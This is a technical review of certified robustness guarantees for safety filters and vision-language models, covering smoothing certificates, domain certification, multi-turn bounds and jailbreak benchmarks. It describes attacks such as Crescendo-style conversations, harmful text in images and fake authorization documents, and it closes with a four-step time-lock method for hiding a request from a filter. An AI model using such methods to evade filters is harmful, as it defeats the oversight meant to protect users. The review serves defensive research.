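The radius of 3.76 applies when the attacker appends one token, while 3.07 is the average of the largest certifiable text budgets, so the two hybrid figures don't describe one joint guarantee. A separate test with the same average text budget found a mean radius of 3.21 at the largest certifiable budgets.

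The 100 memes are also a favorable sample, because they are the ones for which the text-only or hybrid method could certify at least one token. This selection rule implies that the other 300 had no such certificate, in which case the hybrid text budget would average only about 0.8 tokens over all 400.

Certified accuracy is a better measure of robustness to joint attacks. Against three appended tokens combined with an image change of 0.5, the method certified 38% of examples with σ = 0.5 and 36% with σ = 1.0. It certified almost none against five or more appended tokens, even with hardly any change to the image.

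Higher values of β increase the text budget but reduce the number of memes certified. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the average budget grew from 2.29 to 4.00 tokens, while the share of memes certified fell from 82% to 59%. All the percentages in this comparison correspond to multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the sample was very small.

The results are much weaker when the attacker can replace words in the meme. The average text budget was 1.02 tokens for the text-only certificate and 0.33 for the hybrid one. Since budgets are whole numbers, an average of 0.33 means at least two thirds of the memes had a budget of zero. Delattre and colleagues attribute this partly to the memes. Replacing "love" with "hate" in one of them can change the filter's decision about the image and text together. A benign confounder may differ from a hateful meme by only a word or two, so the limit that Chen and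 colleagues call the Human Bound applies here too.

The hybrid method took about 500 seconds to certify each input on one H100 GPU using 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 156 seconds for the image-only method. It takes longer because it repeats the test for several text budgets. Nearly all of the time went to running LLaVA-Guard, and the certificate calculations took less than a second. A faster version tests all budgets in one run and takes 44 seconds, but it reduced the average radius from 2.07 to 1.55 in the reported comparison.

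### How much the low threshold contributes

Delattre and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, the value that Chen and colleagues had calibrated for text filters. This low threshold accounts for most of the certified image radius. In the image-only formula, R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.91. An input that the filter flags on exactly half of its noisy copies therefore gets a radius of about 3.91σ, whereas a majority vote, with τ = 0.5, would give it a radius of zero.

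The average image-only radius of 3.99 must come from the experiments with σ = 1.0, because σ = 0.5 can't produce a radius above about 3.6 with 10,000 copies. At σ = 1.0, the filter flags about 53% of the noisy copies of an input with a radius of 3.99. A majority vote would give that input a radius of 0.08.

The threshold matters even more for joint attacks. The next table shows the image radius that remains after the attacker changes a given number of tokens, calculated from the masking formula with β = 0.25.

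| Changed tokens | p_A = 0.99, τ = 0.000046 | p_A = 0.90, τ = 0.000046 | p_A = 0.99, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24σ | 5.19σ | 2.33σ |
| 1 | 5.31σ | 3.82σ | None |
| 2 | 4.17σ | None | None |
| 3 | 2.40σ | None | None |
| 4 | None | None | None |

As with text alone, a majority vote can't certify even one changed token at this noise level.

Delattre and colleagues don't report how often harmless pairs exceed this threshold. A harmless meme that looks unsafe in just one of 10,000 noisy copies exceeds it. The benign confounders in the Hateful Memes data would be a good test, since they closely resemble harmful memes.

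The threshold also affects how to interpret their attack on the smoothed filter. They optimized the suffix and the image together for 20 examples and report a "Safe" rate of 74% within the certified limits and 90% with four extra tokens. They define this rate inconsistently, but their conclusion makes sense only if it is the share of noisy copies labeled safe. The certificate would fail only if that share exceeded 99.995%, so the attack didn't break it. However, they estimated the share from 1,000 copies, too few to tell whether it had crossed that threshold. A filter that used a majority vote would have let many of these inputs through.

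### What the joint certificate covers

The certificate covers the filter's "unsafe" label, not the model that answers requests, and it can't help when the filter misses the original harm. The experiments started from memes that LLaVA-Guard had already flagged, so they don't measure how many harmful combinations it misses. The failures that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found in three general-purpose models suggest this number could be large. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), an earlier benchmark of harm that arises only when image and text are combined, attributes part of the difficulty of recognizing such harm to the knowledge and reasoning required.

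Delattre and colleagues also ran their method on 1,680 inputs from MM-SafetyBench, a general test of multimodal safety. Only 7.5% of the inputs were harmful solely when the image and text were combined. For those, the average text budget was 3.62 tokens and the average image radius was 3.37. The low share reflects how the benchmark was built. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as a test in which the image usually carries the harm and the text is benign or indirect. The proof would apply to any input the filter flags, including these.

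*SAGG* (2026) offers another joint certificate, one that doesn't use noise. It applies to models in which a separate encoder processes each input and a linear classifier adds up their contributions. If each encoder has a known Lipschitz constant, one can bound how much simultaneous changes to all the inputs could reduce the winning label's lead. But changing a word in these models shifts the scores by the same amount whatever the picture shows. They therefore can't represent a word that makes one picture dangerous and another safe, which limits the certificate's use for harm that arises only from the combination of image and text.

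### Certificates for audio, video and robots

The closest result for an answering model in another medium is for speech. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, studied an agent that listens and speaks at the same time. An attacker adds sound too faint for a person to notice over the user's speech. These attacks made the unprotected agent give a response the attacker had chosen in 91.7% of trials and comply with harmful requests in 76.2%.

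The certified version adds Gaussian noise to the agent's numerical encoding of the sound, before the agent rounds it to a fixed set of codes. A judge sorts each spoken response into one of a few classes, and the most common class over 1,000 noisy runs becomes the final decision. The smoothing proof holds for any base model, so it covers the rounding step, the dialogue model and the judge together. This version certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. With a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.25 and 1,000 runs, the largest radius it could certify was 0.616.

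That limit corresponds to added sound about 26 decibels below the threshold of audibility. The strongest attacks Shamsaie and Modarressi tested reached the threshold, with an amplitude about 20 times the limit. They therefore call the certificate a guaranteed floor and don't claim that it covers those attacks. They also trained a faster agent that runs without the 1,000 noisy copies, and it reduced the two success rates to 8.3% and 9.1%. Those reductions were measured in tests but aren't certified, because the certificate applies only to the slower version.

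A radius for audio also depends on where the noise is added. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that adding noise to the waveform and adding it to features computed from the waveform give guarantees about different changes. The 0.5 for the speech agent therefore can't be compared with an image radius of 0.5, or with a radius for raw sound.

Work on video is less developed. The MMCert experiment on emotions certifies labels for clips with sound, but those labels are unrelated to safety. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy and Gushchin, 2026) describes research on robust video classifiers as scattered across incompatible implementations. The benchmark includes 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defenses, and it measures how often attacks succeed rather than provable robustness.

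*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies a robot's actions against a patch placed in the scene. The attacker can fill one small region of each camera image with any pixels and can move the region over time. The defense uses a set of masks, at least one of which always covers the region, wherever it is. The system computes an action with one mask applied, then adds each mask in turn as a second one and checks that the action hardly changes. One of these second masks must hide the whole patch, so the action the robot carries out is close to one computed without the attacker's influence.

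In simulation, one robot model completed 94% of tasks under patch attack with every action certified, and another completed 62%. On a real robot, the patch reduced the success rate from 90% to 40% over ten trials. The defense raised it to 60%, and half of those successes were fully certified.

The certificate guarantees consistent actions. To conclude that the robot will complete its task, Lu and colleagues must also assume that any sequence of actions that passes the checks leads to success. The attacker can't change the written instruction, so the certificate doesn't cover image and text altered together.

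A consistent action can still be dangerous. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that corrects a robot's actions before it carries them out. A vision-language model identifies the most critical obstacle and its position, and a control method called a control barrier function adjusts any action that might cause a collision. This constrains the physical action directly, whatever image or instruction led to it. But the correction depends on the vision-language model finding the right obstacle, and an altered image could cause errors there too.

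## Can a guarantee cover more than small changes to a known input?

The certificates so far cover only small changes to one known input, but chatbot users can send any input. Researchers have tried four ways to cover more. One limits the probability of a given answer for every possible prompt, but it suits only assistants with a narrow subject. The other three deal with changes in meaning, whole conversations, or random samples of prompts, and their guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check or that an attacker can ignore.

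### A bound that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider assistants that should discuss only one subject. In their example, a health chatbot declines to help with tax fraud, then offers a five-point plan when the user repeats the request with odd symbols at the end. Their method, VALID, limits how likely the chatbot is to give any particular off-topic answer, whatever the user types.

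VALID uses two models. The large model L writes the answers. The guide G is a small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. G computes how probable an answer is as a piece of such text, without receiving the user's prompt.

1. L writes an answer y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
2. The system computes L(y | x), the probability that L gave to this answer, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to it.
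3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), the system returns the answer. The developer chooses k, which limits how much likelier an answer may be under L than under G, per token.
4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and tries again. After T failed attempts it abstains.

This procedure is called rejection sampling, and the proof takes only a few lines. In any one attempt, L proposes y with probability L(y | x). If that probability is above 2^(kN) · G(y), the system always rejects y. If it is not, the chance of returning y in that attempt is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Adding up T attempts gives, for the whole system M,

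$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

If k = 4 and a medical guide gives each token of a 20-token answer about tax fraud a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻⁴⁰. Since 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, the system returns that answer with a probability of at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ times T. A medical answer whose tokens each have a guide probability of 0.1 always passes the test, because its limit is above 1.

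An ordinary jailbreak makes the forbidden answer more likely, but here that leads to rejection. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that orders the model to repeat the sentence makes it very probable, so the test may reject it. If the prompt instead asks more vaguely which animal drinks milk, the sentence may pass, but only because the model seldom gives it as the answer. The attacker's best prompt therefore raises the answer's probability to the test's limit without exceeding it.

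Emde and colleagues state and test the theorem for text prompts. However, the proof uses x only through the number L(y | x), so x could also be a picture together with a request. The bound would then hold for every picture and every wording, however far they are from a known input. The only requirement is that L(y | x) be the actual probability that the system samples the answer y. For a model that always picks its highest-scoring token, that probability is 1, and with k = 4 the system would return only answers to which the guide gives a probability of at least 1/16 per token on average.

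The guide's lack of access to the prompt would also be a bigger problem with pictures. A correct answer may contain a name printed on a label in the photograph, and the guide would assign that answer a very low probability because it receives neither the photograph nor the question. The system would therefore reject some good answers because they describe the picture accurately.

### From one string to all harmful strings

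VALID's bound applies to one exact string, but the same harmful content can be worded in many ways. Suppose the tax-fraud answer has seven equally suitable tokens at each of its 20 positions. That makes about 8 × 10¹⁶ versions, and if the probability of each is bounded by 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the bounds add up to almost 10. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this total doesn't limit the chance that the model produces some version of the answer.

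One can also add up the bound over all harmful answers of a given length. If H_N is the set of harmful answers with N tokens, then

$$\Pr(\text{harmful answer of length } N \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(H_N),$$

where G(H_N) is the total probability that the guide gives to the set. To keep the left-hand side below 1% for 20 tokens, k = 4 and one attempt, the guide would have to write a harmful 20-token answer less than once in 10²⁶ samples. Nobody could confirm that by sampling.

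Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable. They instead define a domain certificate by the highest limit on the probability of any single forbidden answer, and in practice compute it from a finite list of examples. They suggest that a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one answer from such a list per year should aim for a limit of about 10⁻⁹. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so with 10,000 answers on the list, the total probability could be 10⁻⁵, or about 3,000 such answers a year.

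The method suits narrow assistants because the guide must assign much higher probability to permitted answers than to forbidden ones. A small guide model trained only on medical text will assign low probability to tax advice. A general assistant has to discuss chemistry, computer security and crime fiction, and a guide that assigned high probability to all of those answers would probably accept many dangerous ones too.

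Even a narrow assistant can give harmful answers on its own subject. Emde and colleagues concede that the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a wrong dose could pass as easily as the right one. They say VALID can silence a model but probably can't align it. Judging answers without the prompt also causes errors. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about when a tax report is due, but the same tax assistant might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. Their remedy is to train L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

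Researchers tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰ in each test. In the medical test, L was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. At the value of k that best separated the two kinds of text, the system rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of medical ones.

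Stricter certificates require a lower k, which leads to more false rejections. A limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the test set meant rejecting 15% of the medical answers. Llama-3-8B's score on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with certificates at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. These scores count a question as correct if the model chooses the right option and the system would accept the reference answer, so they don't measure the quality of the text a user would get.

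The off-topic answers in the medical test came from general-knowledge questions on subjects such as geography. The results therefore show that the guide can detect a change of subject, which is easier than detecting harm. The method needs little extra computation, since each attempt adds only one run of a small guide.

### Changes in shape, style or setting

Pixel distances describe changes in meaning poorly, so *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) certifies labels against changes that a person would describe in words, such as "triangular", "soft" or "on a plate". The method applies to CLIP's choice of the closest caption.

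A pair of captions defines the change. For a picture of gyoza, a kind of dumpling, they might be "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The vectors for the two captions span a plane. The method splits the picture's vector into a part that lies in this plane, with length r, and a remainder z_⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the first part toward the second caption and leaves the remainder alone:

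$$\gamma(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi \; e_1 + \sin\varphi \; e_2) + z_\perp.$$

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle φ stands for how triangular the gyoza has become. One label's lead over another is then

$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where A, B and C are fixed numbers for that picture and pair of labels. The label can change only where some lead reaches zero, and the equation has an exact solution. If A is 0.02, B is −0.05, C is 0.01 and the picture starts at φ = 0, the lead begins at 0.03 and disappears at 32.5 degrees. Solving the equation for every pair of labels divides the whole range into intervals with a known label, without any sampling.

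In the gyoza example, the label stays the same for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". The label becomes "dumplings" 63% of the way to "soft", and it never changes on the way to "on a plate".

All of this is proved for the rotated vectors. Applying it to a real photograph of triangular gyoza assumes that the photograph's vector would lie on the same path. Yang and colleagues allow for error by letting the true vector lie up to a distance δ from the path. The label is then guaranteed not to change if its lead over each rival is greater than δ times the distance between its vector and the rival's. The researchers tried a range of values for δ but did not measure how large it is for real pictures.

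Yang and colleagues assume that matching pictures and captions lie within δ of each other, but δ could be very large. In the earlier CLIP example, the picture and its own caption had a similarity of 0.30, or a distance of 1.18. The two captions had a similarity of 0.7, or a distance of 0.77. The lead would have to exceed 0.92, but it was only 0.05. Yang and colleagues note that their bound becomes conservative when picture and text vectors are far apart, and with these numbers it would be vacuous.

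To test the path itself, they compared it with sequences of pictures in which one attribute gradually changes. They measured how far the two disagreed about the share of the range that keeps the original label. When captions alone defined the change, the average disagreement was at most 9.6 percentage points for generated pictures. For real photographs, it was 26.8 points for aircraft seen from different angles and zero in several other cases. Some of those zeros mean little, since the label may never have changed in either sequence. The vision-language model had also ordered the real photographs, so this comparison was not fully independent.

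A developer who filters pictures with CLIP could use this method to learn which changes are likely to flip a label. But the certificate covers one attribute at a time, and an attacker can change several at once or choose another picture.

### Conversations of several turns

The text certificates described earlier cover a single prompt, but many attackers spread a request over several messages. In a Crescendo attack, the user begins with a harmless question and moves step by step toward the forbidden one. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that a model stays safe through k turns. Their attacker sees the state of the conversation before choosing each message, but every message must stay within a few character edits, usually five, of a reference message.

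The simplest bound multiplies the probabilities of staying safe in each turn. If p is the lowest such probability over all safe states of the conversation and all permitted messages, the model stays safe for k turns with a probability of at least p^k. With p = 0.95, this guarantees about 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty, and a developer who needed 90% could allow only two turns.

Liu and colleagues first try to improve on this by sorting conversations into clusters, with separate limits for turns that stay within a cluster and turns that move to another. In their example of 20 turns, 17 stay within a cluster and are each 98% safe, while three move and are each 70% safe. Multiplying these gives 24%, which they compare with 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But if a move is only 70% safe, p can't be 0.9, and the simple bound would be 0.7²⁰, which is below 0.1%. The 24% also depends on there being only three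 moves. If an attacker could move to another cluster at every turn, this bound would fall below 0.1% too.

Their second idea is safety persistence. Each state s of the conversation has a safety margin Δ(s), its distance from the nearest unsafe state. The system is (α, β)-persistent if, from every safe state and for every permitted attacker,

$$\Pr\big[\, s' \text{ is safe and } \Delta(s') \ge (1-\alpha)\,\Delta(s) \,\big] \ge \beta,$$

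where s′ is the next state. The model must, in other words, stay safe and keep most of its margin with a probability of at least β. Applying this turn after turn gives a bound of β^k.

Liu and colleagues present this as an improvement whenever β is greater than p, but β can't exceed p under their own definitions. Any turn that preserves both safety and margin also preserves safety, so β^k is never better than the simple bound. To show the benefit, they compare a system with β = 0.98, which could run for five turns at 90% safety, with one that has p = 0.9 and could run for one, but no single system can have both values.

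They also combine the two ideas in one formula, which multiplies the cluster bound by β once for every move between clusters. This combined bound can't exceed the cluster bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 at five turns they report 36% for the combined bound and 34% for the cluster bound, so the reported gain doesn't follow from the theorem.

The table gives their results for six models. "Measured" is the share of simulated Crescendo-style conversations in which every answer was safe.

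| Model | Simple bound, 5 turns | Reported bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Reported bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33% | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 29% | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 22% | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

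The reported bound for LLaMA-2 falls to 2% at 20 turns. Even if all these bounds were valid, a guarantee that GPT-4o stays safe through ten turns about a third of the time would be too weak to rely on.

Liu and colleagues take the higher measured figures as confirmation that the attacks did not violate the bounds. This is weak support, because the attacks used fixed templates with a few character edits, and the researchers describe them as weaker than the original Crescendo attack. A stronger attack might have lowered the measured figures.

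The persistence assumption is also very hard to check. Liu and colleagues derive it from smoothness conditions on the conversation, but concede that these conditions give β = 0 in many practical settings. In the experiments, they estimate β from 100 sampled pairs of state and message for each cluster. But β is defined by the worst case over all safe states and all permitted messages, and there are about 20 trillion ways to replace five letters in a 50-letter message. A hundred random samples could easily miss the few successful attacks. Even if all 100 met the condition, the 95% lower bound on β would be 0.97, which guarantees at most a 55% chance of staying safe for 20 turns.

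There is reason to doubt that real conversations are persistent. If α is 0.2, ten turns that each satisfy the condition could leave only 11% of the original margin, yet the eleventh turn must still be as safe as the first. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe even though each turn's risk score stays below the filter's threshold. In such a conversation, the danger grows as the margin shrinks, so a single β for all states would have to be low enough to hold for the last turns before the failure.

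The formal guarantee covers only small spelling changes to messages specified in advance. Liu and colleagues state that it does not extend to attacks that work through meaning, such as Crescendo.

### Averages over sampled inputs

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, offer a faster way to rate a vision-language model's resistance to jailbreaks. An image generator produces many pictures similar to a given one. The model answers a set of prompts with each picture attached, and a classifier estimates the probability that each answer is toxic. With n pictures and m prompts, the score is

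$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}} \cdot \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\; q_{ij} - t_{ij}),$$

where q_ij and t_ij are the probabilities that the answer is non-toxic and toxic. The highest possible score is about 1.25.

Li, Chen and Ho claim that R is also a certified image radius. According to their theorem, if the original answer to a prompt is non-toxic, no change to the picture smaller than R in ℓ2 distance can make it toxic. But R is an average over all the prompts, and the theorem applies it to each of them. Suppose there are two prompts, and the non-toxic probability exceeds the toxic probability by 1.00 for the first and by 0.02 for the second. The average gap is 0.51, so R is 0.64. The second prompt's own score would be only 0.025, yet the theorem gives it the same radius of 0.64.

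The proof also has a gap because it relies on a property of Gaussian smoothing that holds when the noise is added to the picture itself. The Retention Score feeds Gaussian numbers into a generator, which turns them into new pictures, and shifting the user's picture is not the same as shifting those numbers. Even if the noise were added to the picture, the guarantee would cover an averaged score, not the answer the user gets from the original model.

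It may still be useful as a test score. The table compares it with the success rate of Qi and colleagues' visual jailbreak. The comparison uses generated photographs of faces and a limit of 16/255.

| Model | Average Retention Score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.58 | 42% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 50% |
| LLaVA | 0.24 | 58% |

The score and the attack success rate rank the models in the same order, and for LLaVA the score took 33 minutes to compute while the attack took almost 17 hours. But the comparison covers only three models, and the two measures disagree within LLaVA. Of the four groups of faces tested on it, photographs of men had the lowest score, which should mean the highest risk, but attacks on them succeeded least often.

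The score needs only the model's answers, so Li, Chen and Ho could also apply it to commercial services. GPT-4V scored 1.21. Google's Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.25 with its safety blocking turned off and 1.25 at the strictest setting. The 1.25 is nearly the maximum and reflects how rarely the service gave toxic answers to this set of prompts, but it doesn't rule out that a small change to a picture could produce a toxic answer.

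Other researchers explicitly certify an average. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts, which can include pictures. The system draws prompts from it at random, evaluates the answers, and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of acceptable ones. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) does the same for conversations. It links harmful questions that have related meanings in a network, and each conversation follows a random path through the network.

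*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same calculation to put an upper bound on the share of attacks that a judge misses. If the judge catches all of 300 randomly drawn attacks, its true miss rate is at most 1.0% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the 300.

Attackers have no reason to meet that condition. Someone who finds one attack that the judge misses can send it again and publish it for others to copy, and the miss rate on the attacks the system receives may then approach 100%. The 1.0% would still be correct for the original distribution. These statistical certificates rely on randomly sampled inputs, which an attacker can choose, whereas randomized smoothing relies on random noise that the defender draws.

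Chaudhary and colleagues accept this limitation. They argue that statistical certificates are the strongest guarantees attainable in practice, because some failures are inevitable in such a large space of prompts and verifying a network's internals does not scale. VALID is an exception, since its bound holds for every prompt, though only for one string at a time.

An average can, however, prove that a model is unsafe, because the worst case is at least as bad as the average. Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, gives safe advice in at most 10% of driving scenes that involve a right turn in the rain. *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed limits on a model's risk for each prompt, then samples 300 prompts designed to extract private information. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of such prompts were risky for each of five models. The method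 counts a prompt as safe when the limits don't show whether it is risky, which can only lower the estimate.

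## How much of the real risk do these guarantees cover?

The guarantees cover small changes to inputs that a system already handles safely. Recent evaluations find that multimodal models often fail on other kinds of input, such as reworded requests, writing inside a picture, pairs of harmless-looking inputs and long conversations. Tighter proofs would not cover most of these attacks, because the attacks differ from any known input by far more than a few tokens or a faint change in brightness.

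### Attacks outside the certified sets

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) defines an attack as a change to each input that stays below a small size limit. Most certificates use the same definition, but some of the attacks in the survey do not fit it. Of the 65 studies it compares, 14 concern hidden instructions and other ways of taking control of a model. Another 11 concern corrupted training data, which damages the model before the user's input arrives.

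Several benchmarks measure how well attacks work when they are not limited to small changes. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) combines 272 harmful aims with six ways of framing a request, five kinds of picture, and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or as writing in the image). It tests 16 models on all 16,320 combinations. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi et al., 2026) tests 16 models on more than 1,000 image-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai et al., 2025) tests 17 models on 2,000 harmful requests, both as single prompts and in conversations of two to eight turns.

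| Kind of attack | Measured result | Nearest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Success differs by over 40 points between ways of framing the same aims (Wang and colleagues) | About two replaced tokens, or one added block of up to 30 |
| Harmful text inside an image | 41% success, against 51% for plain text (Wang and colleagues) | An ℓ2 distance of about 4 |
| Harmless-looking pairs | No safe answer to 30% to 64% of pairs, depending on the model (Liu and colleagues) | Small changes to pairs that the filter already flags |
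| Long conversations | For GPT-4o, 15% success with one prompt and 51% after eight turns (Zhu and colleagues) | A few changed characters in each message of a known conversation |

Story, academic and structured framings worked best. Changing only the framing moved the success rate by 91 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by 9 for GPT-5. Erase-and-check would cover a framing that kept the harmful request word for word and added one block of at most 30 tokens, if the filter flagged the plain request. Text on both sides of the request would count as two blocks, and a thorough rewording replaces far more than two tokens.

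Text written in an image is even further outside the certified sets. Turning one white pixel black changes three color values by 1 each, which moves the image by √3, or about 1.73. This is more than 1.60, the largest radius that could be certified in the LLaVA experiment. A letter made of 20 black pixels moves the image by 7.7, about twice the average radius of the certified meme filter.

Instructions written in an image were less effective on average than plain text, even after Wang and colleagues excluded cases in which the model misread the image. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, similarly reports a success rate of 47% when the text states the harmful intent and 32% when the image carries it. But results vary widely between models. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the success rate differed by 50 points between text and image instructions.

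The content of an image can also make a model more willing to help. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, attacks succeeded 35% of the time with no image, 36% with an image of plain noise, and 48% with a picture of an authorization document. Pixel distance does not measure how official a document looks. Newer models may have a related weakness, since Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than its Opus 5.

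Liu and colleagues tested models on pairs that are harmful only in combination. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to 67% of the pairs overall, but to only 41% of those that were requests for practical help with something harmful. The researchers also rewrote each pair as a single sentence with the same meaning, and 12 of the 13 models compared responded less safely to the pair than to the sentence.

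The rise in success rate over long conversations is probably somewhat exaggerated. Zhu and colleagues used many requests that three models had already blocked, which lowers the success rate for single prompts. They also edited refusals out of the conversations, which gave the tested models a history of cooperation. However, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes similar failures when danger builds over several turns. In its examples, only Claude Opus 4.5 consistently refused once the unsafe intent became explicit.

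People who write attacks by hand also succeed fairly often. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) used 363 scenarios written by experienced testers, each with and without an image, in English and Spanish. The attack success rate ranged from 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41% against Pixtral Large. Adding an image made little difference on average.

Ford and colleagues report that success rates fell in three of four model families since the previous generation. But they compare earlier results in English with a newer average over both languages. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18%, barely below its predecessor's 19%, while the Pixtral models' rate fell from 62% to 50%.

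None of these benchmarks focuses on the optimized pixel changes that image certificates address. Zhu and colleagues left these changes out because most users lack the technical knowledge to make them. The results therefore show considerable risk outside the certified sets, but they do not show that the risk inside them is small.

### Certificates for wrong decisions

A certificate guarantees that the system's decision on the original input stays the same within a certified radius, even if that decision is wrong. Suppose a filter that decides by majority vote labels a harmful image "safe" on 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies, with σ = 0.5. This wrong label gets the same radius as the cat picture, 1.11, so the filter provably lets through every image within that distance. Similarly, a model that answers a harmful request on nearly every noisy copy can have a valid certificate for answering it.

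Filters often make such mistakes. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture and risks shared worldwide, tested GuardReasoner-VL, a model that classifies combined image and text inputs. GuardReasoner-VL labeled 35% of the unsafe inputs in one group and 50% in another as safe.

Researchers who certify safety filters usually certify only the label "unsafe", which avoids certifying this kind of mistake but leaves the missed inputs without any guarantee. The share of harmful attempts that a guarantee covers is then

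$$\text{coverage} = s \times f \times c,$$

where s is the share of attempts that are small changes to some plainly harmful input, f is the share of those original inputs that the filter flags, and c is the share of the flagged inputs whose certificate is large enough. If s were 20%, f 65% and c 50%, the guarantee would cover 6.5% of attempts. Better proofs can raise only c. Attackers control s, and they can reduce it to zero by choosing another kind of attack.

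A developer can raise f by making the system refuse more, but this can also make it respond worse to harmless requests. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest safety score, 70%, but responded properly to only 63% of harmless pairs that contained a sensitive-looking word or picture. Ovis2.5-9B had the lowest safety score, 36%, and responded properly to 90% of the harmless pairs.

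### Theoretical limits on filters

No program that filters a model's outputs can enforce every rule perfectly. Such a program, called a guard, is perfect for a rule if it blocks every output the rule forbids and passes every output it permits. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a model that can produce any finite text, a perfect guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine, for every text, whether the rule permits it.

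If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. To learn whether the rule forbids a text, one can search through prompts and random choices until the model produces that text, then check whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends, so the rule is decidable.

Rules about what a program does when it runs are often undecidable. Adding a last line that deletes the user's files to any harmless program creates a new program that does damage only if the original one finishes. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it finishes, so a guard that blocks all the damaging programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

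This theorem has limited practical relevance. Real models have a maximum answer length, so their possible answers are finite, and a complete list could in principle settle every case, though it would be impossibly long. Amer and colleagues also point out that their result sets no minimum average error, so a guard can still be accurate in ordinary use. They recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and attacker, instead of requiring that a system never produce something.

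Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, derive a limit that depends on computing time. They prove that, for some models, there are harmful prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The solution to the puzzle is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

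which is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. The attacker creates n by multiplying two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows them can replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 5, q = 11 and t = 10, for instance, the exponent drops from 1,024 to 24. Real puzzles use enormous primes, and the assumption is that anyone who doesn't know them must do all t squarings one after another.

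The attack then has four steps.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to the puzzle as the key.
2. A text generator normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker gives it the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of those numbers, and it produces an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The filter does not have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell that the numbers behind the words were not random.
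4. The main model works out the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

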